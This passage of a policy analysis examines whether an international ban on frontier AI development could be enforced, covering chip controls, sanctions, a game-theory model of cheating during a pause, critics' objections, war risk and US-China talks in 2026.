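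All these measures relied on existing laws meant for other purposes, such as protecting privacy or maintaining the electricity supply. This let governments act quickly, but courts may object if officials use such powers for purposes legislators never intended. For example, a limit on electricity use justified by a power shortage becomes harder to defend once the shortage ends. A ban that might have to last for decades would need its own legal basis.

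### How ready are the United States, the EU, China and Malaysia?

The table compares three major powers with Malaysia, which hosts many large data centres but has little AI administration. It covers powers that governments already have, whether or not they would want to use them for a ban.

| | Tracking chips | Stopping large sites or models | Restricting research |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export licences, but no register of chips at home | Export orders, grid approvals and emergency powers | Can withdraw grants and limit foreigners' access |
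| EU | National export licences, but no register | Can order a general-purpose model off the market | AI law mostly exempts research |
| China | Customs and control over state purchases | State-owned grid and orders to local governments | Strong control over institutions, but AI service rules exempt research |
| Malaysia | Permits for exporting American AI chips | Control over land, planning and electricity | Almost no frontier research to restrict |

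The United States probably has the most relevant expertise and the best view of chip sales, because American companies design most AI chips. It also briefly had the beginnings of a register. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, requiring companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The draft treaty would register any cluster of more than 16 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

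The American government's main problem at present is a lack of will. It has asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary agreement, and ABC News noted that the government had not explained how it would monitor them. In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, whose leader had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* describes its aims as keeping the country ahead in AI and recommending ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. A body with those aims is unlikely to propose a ban.

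The EU has clearer legal authority over AI companies, but fewer of them are based there. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, test general-purpose models and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. In serious cases it can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. But the AI Act generally does not cover research and development before a product goes on sale, so the EU would need new legislation to ban that work. Europe's greatest influence over hardware is the Dutch government's power to license exports of ASML's chipmaking machines.

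China divides responsibility among several bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers AI services offered to the public and can have them taken offline. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the chip and computing industries, the National Development and Reform Commission plans energy and large data-centre projects, and the Ministry of Science and Technology manages research funding and ethics rules. The police and the Ministry of State Security would handle investigations. There seems to be no public figure for what any of these bodies spends on AI enforcement, so outsiders cannot compare their budgets with those of Western agencies.

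China's recent enforcement suggests that it could shut down its biggest AI projects quickly if its leaders decided to. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025. In the first stage of a campaign that spring, it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products that broke its rules. The Financial Times reported in September that the agency had also told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

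Smaller projects would be less certain to stay closed, because local officials would again have to enforce a ban against companies that bring jobs and investment to their areas. China's rules for generative AI also exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public. The central government does not want foreigners to check its work either. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept inspections that give third parties access to confidential details of its models and their training.

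Malaysia is a reasonably capable state that has only recently begun to build AI institutions. Its National AI Office opened in December 2024 with an initial budget of 10 million ringgit (a little over $2 million). That would pay for about six technical employees at IFP's American rate, though Malaysian salaries are much lower. In July 2025, under American pressure over smuggling, the government began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or reroute them through the country.

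Malaysian officials could find and disconnect the largest data centres, because these need land, planning permission and a connection to the national grid. Officials would find it much harder to tell whether the chips inside were doing banned training, and many of the companies using the chips are foreign. Foreign inspectors could supply the missing expertise, but Malaysia would need a reason to invite them. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that many developing countries put access to AI technology ahead of regulating it, and data centres have become an important source of investment in Johor.

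## Could a coalition enforce the ban beyond its own members?

Suppose the United States, China and several dozen other countries formed a coalition to ban AI research. They would still have three hard cases to deal with:

- A capable state refuses to join and keeps developing frontier AI.
- A capable member signs the agreement and then secretly breaks it.
- A weak state becomes a haven because its government cannot stop developers who move there.

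A small amount of evasion would matter more than under most bans. A factory that illegally makes a few thousand tonnes of CFC-11 does limited damage to the ozone layer. If the ban's supporters are right about superintelligence, a single successful project could kill everyone, inside and outside the coalition.

| Measure | Most useful against | Main cost to the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off chips | States that cannot make their own | Lost sales, retaliation |
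| Trade bans and sanctions | States that depend on trade with members | Higher prices, quarrels among members |
| Aid for enforcement | Weak but willing governments | Inspectors' pay, compensation for lost investment |
| Sabotage | Known sites in a hostile state | Retaliation, better-hidden projects |
| Military force | Known sites in a state without nuclear weapons | Deaths, risk of a wider war |

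### Who controls the chips

Most of the coalition's power over non-members would come from hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its sample, China had 15 percent, and all other countries shared the remaining 10 percent. These shares are rough because the sample covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity in early 2025, and companies have built many large sites since.

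A few companies dominate each stage of chip production. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty, points out that AI chips depend on TSMC, ASML, a few American designers and three makers of fast memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The team thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

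A coalition without China would be much weaker. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending American export controls, so he had a reason to emphasise the gap. But China can retaliate. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* cites International Energy Agency data showing that China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent. Chipmakers depend on some of them, such as gallium.

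The groups that countries have formed so far have other aims. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative with 26 signatories, tries to make AI supply chains less dependent on China. In November 2026 ten countries signed its latest declaration. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists Japan and South Korea among them but not Taiwan or the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, launched in July, now has 37 members, including Russia, Brazil and Malaysia. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Pax Silica is only a political declaration, so its members don't have to cut off anyone's chip supply.

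### A capable state that refuses

The coalition could begin by refusing to sell chips to a country that cannot make its own. Members would also have to stop renting computing power to that country's companies, because a developer can train a model on chips abroad. Chipmakers would lose some sales, but few people, if any, would die as a result. The restrictions would work slowly, as the country's existing chips wore out.

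Whether a halt in chip sales worked fast enough would depend on the pace of research. Suppose the country has 100,000 H100s when sales stop, and half of its remaining chips fail or become useless every three years. After six years it has 25,000. If the compute needed for a given model has kept falling to a third each year, those chips can do what 18 million could have done at the start. If research has slowed to a tenth of that pace, they can do only what 48,000 could have done, which is less than half the country's original capacity. The MIRI team expects that a country with little compute would need many years of research to overcome its disadvantage. That is plausible for an isolated country, but methods that leaked from elsewhere would shorten that time.

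The coalition could also penalize countries that stay outside. The MIRI team suggests banning imports of AI services from non-members and restricting their supply of raw materials for chips. It also suggests broader sanctions and visa bans for non-members with many chips. Members would get access to supervised computing clusters for permitted uses. But sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, so a member that trades heavily with the target has a reason to enforce them loosely.

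If sanctions failed, the draft treaty would let the coalition escalate to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or disabling hardware. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a similar escalation without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rival powers to sabotage any project that threatens to give one country dominance, and think the fear of sabotage could deter such projects. Deterrence would work only if each side could detect a dangerous project in time and knew what the other considered dangerous.

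The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. It caused no known deaths, but it spread to tens of thousands of computers outside the plant, and Iran replaced the centrifuges and later installed many more. Sabotaging a data centre might similarly delay its owner by months rather than years, and the owner would probably hide the next data centre better.

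None of these measures would work well against the United States or China if either refused. Each has nuclear weapons and a large stock of chips, and sanctions on either would hurt its trading partners. The MIRI team therefore treats both as necessary founders of the coalition.

### A member that cheats

A capable member already has the chips and trained staff for a secret project. The coalition could look for such projects through inspections, intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers. The draft treaty also makes it harder to evade the ban by leaving. A member that withdraws has to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left, requires only three months' notice.

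These rules would do little to restrain the United States or China, because either could veto a penalty against itself. If one cheated, the other's most credible response would be to restart its own research.

The economist Li Gan analyses this threat in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). His model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. They agree to stop making AI more capable for 36 months, while safety research continues and both keep adding chips. Gan asks how long each side can deter the other from secretly advancing.

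The model starts with how quickly a follower that cheats could catch up:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap

The second term is what the follower learns from the leader's methods. It shrinks as the gap closes, so a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The leader has those 12 months, its response window, to discover the cheating and restart.

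The response window shrinks during the pause, even if nobody cheats. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more chips and progresses faster. A follower that starts cheating after 24 months would catch up in 5.7 months.

Gan then gives each country a payoff for each outcome:

- 3.2 if it cheats and the other side does not respond in time
- 2.5 if both comply
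- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other side advances

If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it restarts and both countries race. The follower then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating when:

2.5 ≥ chance of discovery × 1.0 + (1 − chance of discovery) × 3.2

This holds if the chance of discovery is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent. Monitoring has to reach that chance within the response window, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. In Gan's example, the cost to each country works out as:

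cost of monitoring = 10.34 ÷ response window in months

Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0), so it will not pay more than that for monitoring. The table compares the cost of monitoring with this gain, and the last two columns show what happens if monitoring costs half or twice as much.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of monitoring | At half the price | At twice the price |
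|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 1.72 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 2.91 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 3.60 |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the response window falls to 6.89 months. After that, at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. At half the price, cooperation can last until month 31.8. The model no longer applies after that, because the pause would end on schedule before a cheat could catch up. At twice the price, monitoring costs more than 1.5 from the start, so cooperation is never possible.

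### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the model, and says that no evidence guides the values he places on survival and strategic control. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Small changes in the inputs can move the date a long way:

- If the leader needs two months to restart its research, cooperation lasts until month 10.9.
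- If compute doubles every three months instead of six, it also lasts until month 10.9.
- If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and cooperation cannot start unless monitoring is cheaper.
- If both countries also commit to the same safety research, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe, cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

The general mechanism is more convincing than any of these dates. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because the countries keep adding chips, so a freeze on new chips would keep it at 12 months. Gan does not examine this remedy in detail.

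Another weakness is that a 32 percent chance of discovery deters a government that weighs the payoffs exactly as Gan does, but one that cheats anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains by cooperating. People who believe that one breach could end humanity would therefore want much more monitoring than governments would pay for in the model.

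The threat to restart may also not be credible. If racing is as dangerous as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. Gan finds that in this case the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, and that cooperation is possible only until month 10.4.

The model leaves out false alarms, renegotiation and the risk that inspections reveal military secrets. It also has only two countries, so nobody can move a project to a haven. Even when the conditions hold, Gan shows only that cooperation is possible, because both countries could still end up racing.

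### A weak state that becomes a haven

A haven might have no AI ambitions of its own but host a company that moved there to escape the ban, or a project secretly sponsored by a coalition member. Punishing the host government would then miss the people responsible. The draft treaty instead forbids members and their citizens to fund, equip or teach banned research anywhere in the world. The coalition would need to be able to arrest people who broke this rule, which is difficult if the haven refuses to extradite them.

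If the host government wanted to help, aid would probably be the cheapest measure. The earlier estimate assumed ten inspectors for each large data centre at $350,000 per inspector, so staffing 20 sites would cost $70 million a year. The coalition might have to pay much more to replace the investment that data centres bring. The MIRI team recommends technical assistance for poorer members and wants richer ones to pay more of the monitoring costs.

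A very large cluster is unlikely to be built in a weak state, because it needs reliable electricity, cooling and chips that the coalition would be tracking. But a smaller cluster could run on smuggled chips, and a few dozen researchers could work almost anywhere. Aid would achieve little if local officials were protecting the project. The coalition could then threaten to expose those officials, as Saavedra's letters did in Colombia, but only if it could find the site.

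Weak states also have to be willing to cooperate. In an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), Jordan Ryan argues that a closed group of countries will struggle with verification, because it cannot easily see what happens outside its borders, and with legitimacy, because countries that had no part in writing the rules have less reason to obey them. He was criticising a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for democracies to coordinate regulation and share chips. The draft treaty, which gives control to the United States and China, would have the same problem. Ryan would prefer to begin at the United Nations, but a larger body would probably take longer to agree.

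### Would a long pause need ever more surveillance?

Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a permanent pause would require an extremely powerful global authority. As chips and methods improve, more people can train a dangerous model, so enforcers have to watch more people. Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

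If the compute needed for a given training result falls by two-thirds each year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1,700 in ten years, even if chips did not improve. Enforcers would then have to watch anyone with a good computer, instead of the few companies they have to watch now.

The MIRI team proposes banning the research that makes training cheaper. If the ban slowed progress to a tenth of its usual pace, the same training run would still cost about $33 million after ten years. Advocates also say they want a pause only until developers can build superintelligence safely.

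That could take a very long time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that eighty years might be enough. Even at a tenth of the usual pace, the $100 million run would cost only about $15,000 by then. These rough projections suggest that Barnett's argument is strong against a ban lasting generations and much weaker against one lasting ten years.

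### Koonin's case against limiting development

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders. He argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that they cannot control the development of more capable systems worldwide, for three reasons.

The first is verification. Nuclear weapons need large plants and rare materials, which inspectors can look for. Koonin argues that AI gives inspectors nothing similar to look for, because a data centre that trains a language model looks like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. He adds that people can do AI research in a bedroom. The MIRI team replies that developers need huge numbers of chips, which only a few companies can make. The evidence on satellites and electricity use supports the MIRI team for the largest training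 runs and Koonin for small ones. Someone with one computer can study AI but cannot currently train a frontier model with it.

Koonin's second reason is self-interest. He argues that countries obey agreements only when they give up little by doing so, and that AI brings military as well as economic power. He expects democracies to comply openly while authoritarian states cheat. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no leader who understood the danger would want to cheat, because the people of the country that built superintelligence would die with everyone else.

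Gan's example suggests that leaders would not need to be certain of this. With his other numbers unchanged, a leader would expect to do worse by cheating successfully than by complying if they believed that cheating had more than a 34 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. (Gan's own figure is 20 percent.) The disagreement therefore depends largely on what leaders believe about the risk. A single powerful government that put the risk at 5 percent would still be tempted to cheat, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some leaders might put it that low.

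Koonin's third reason is that AI brings benefits that nuclear weapons do not, such as better cancer diagnosis and faster drug development. He expects doctors, farmers and software developers to press governments to abandon a ban. The draft treaty would keep existing models available and allow research on specific applications, which partly answers this objection. But people would lose whatever benefits more capable general-purpose models would have brought, and the loss would grow the longer the ban lasted.

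Koonin would instead strengthen defences against AI-enabled attacks, keep the United States at the frontier of AI and require companies to open their safety records to government. He also favours narrow agreements, for example against using AI to design biological weapons. These might attract more support than a general ban, but they would still face the verification problem he describes, because a computer designing a pathogen looks much like one designing a vaccine. The historian Niall Ferguson, by contrast, argues in a separate paper for the Hoover Institution, where Koonin works, that the race is dangerous enough to justify a rapid move towards AI arms control between the United States and China.

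### The danger of war

Yudkowsky and Soares, who advocate a ban, write that if a country persisted in the banned activity despite international pressure, coalition members might have to attack it, and that saving humanity would justify even a war if the country chose to escalate. They cite the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. An attack on a data centre in Russia or China could start a nuclear war, so a threat to carry one out would be hard to believe. Even a strike that destroyed the chips might not end the project, because the developers may have copies of the model elsewhere. The owners might also shut out inspectors afterwards, as Iran did.

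Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the coalition should state clearly in advance what it would attack, so that nobody starts a war by mistake. They expect that few leaders would risk a confrontation with an alliance of the world's major powers. That is reasonable if the country violating the ban is small and isolated, but much less so if it is one of those major powers.

Whether to attack also depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can accept a considerable risk of war to prevent it, but someone who puts the danger at 1 percent would be reckless to accept a 5 percent risk of nuclear war. Leaders of the same coalition could easily disagree about the danger.

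The coalition could also break up if its members doubt its threat to enforce the ban. The MIRI team warns that countries with their own chips may leave the agreement and join the race if they are not certain that others can stop an illegal project.

### Washington and Beijing after the Shenzhen talks

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, for the third time that year. In September they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to both governments' statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count.

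In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He also said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. After meeting Xi, he told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". But BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

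Xi sounded more favourable to rules. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that he called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. That is much less than offering to stop developing frontier AI or to admit foreign inspectors. Calling for restraint is also easier for the country that is behind.

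The most specific result concerned military AI. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. The promise covers how armies use AI, so both countries could keep it while developing more capable models as fast as they liked.

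Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries, and China objected. A coalition would need the same power to stop non-members from renting compute. But the United States is using that power to stay ahead of China. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

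The talks therefore show more about what the two governments want than about what they could enforce. Neither has proposed a ban, and the American government has rejected international limits on development. Some politicians would go further, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who called after the summit for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections, but President Trump can still veto a bill. He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.
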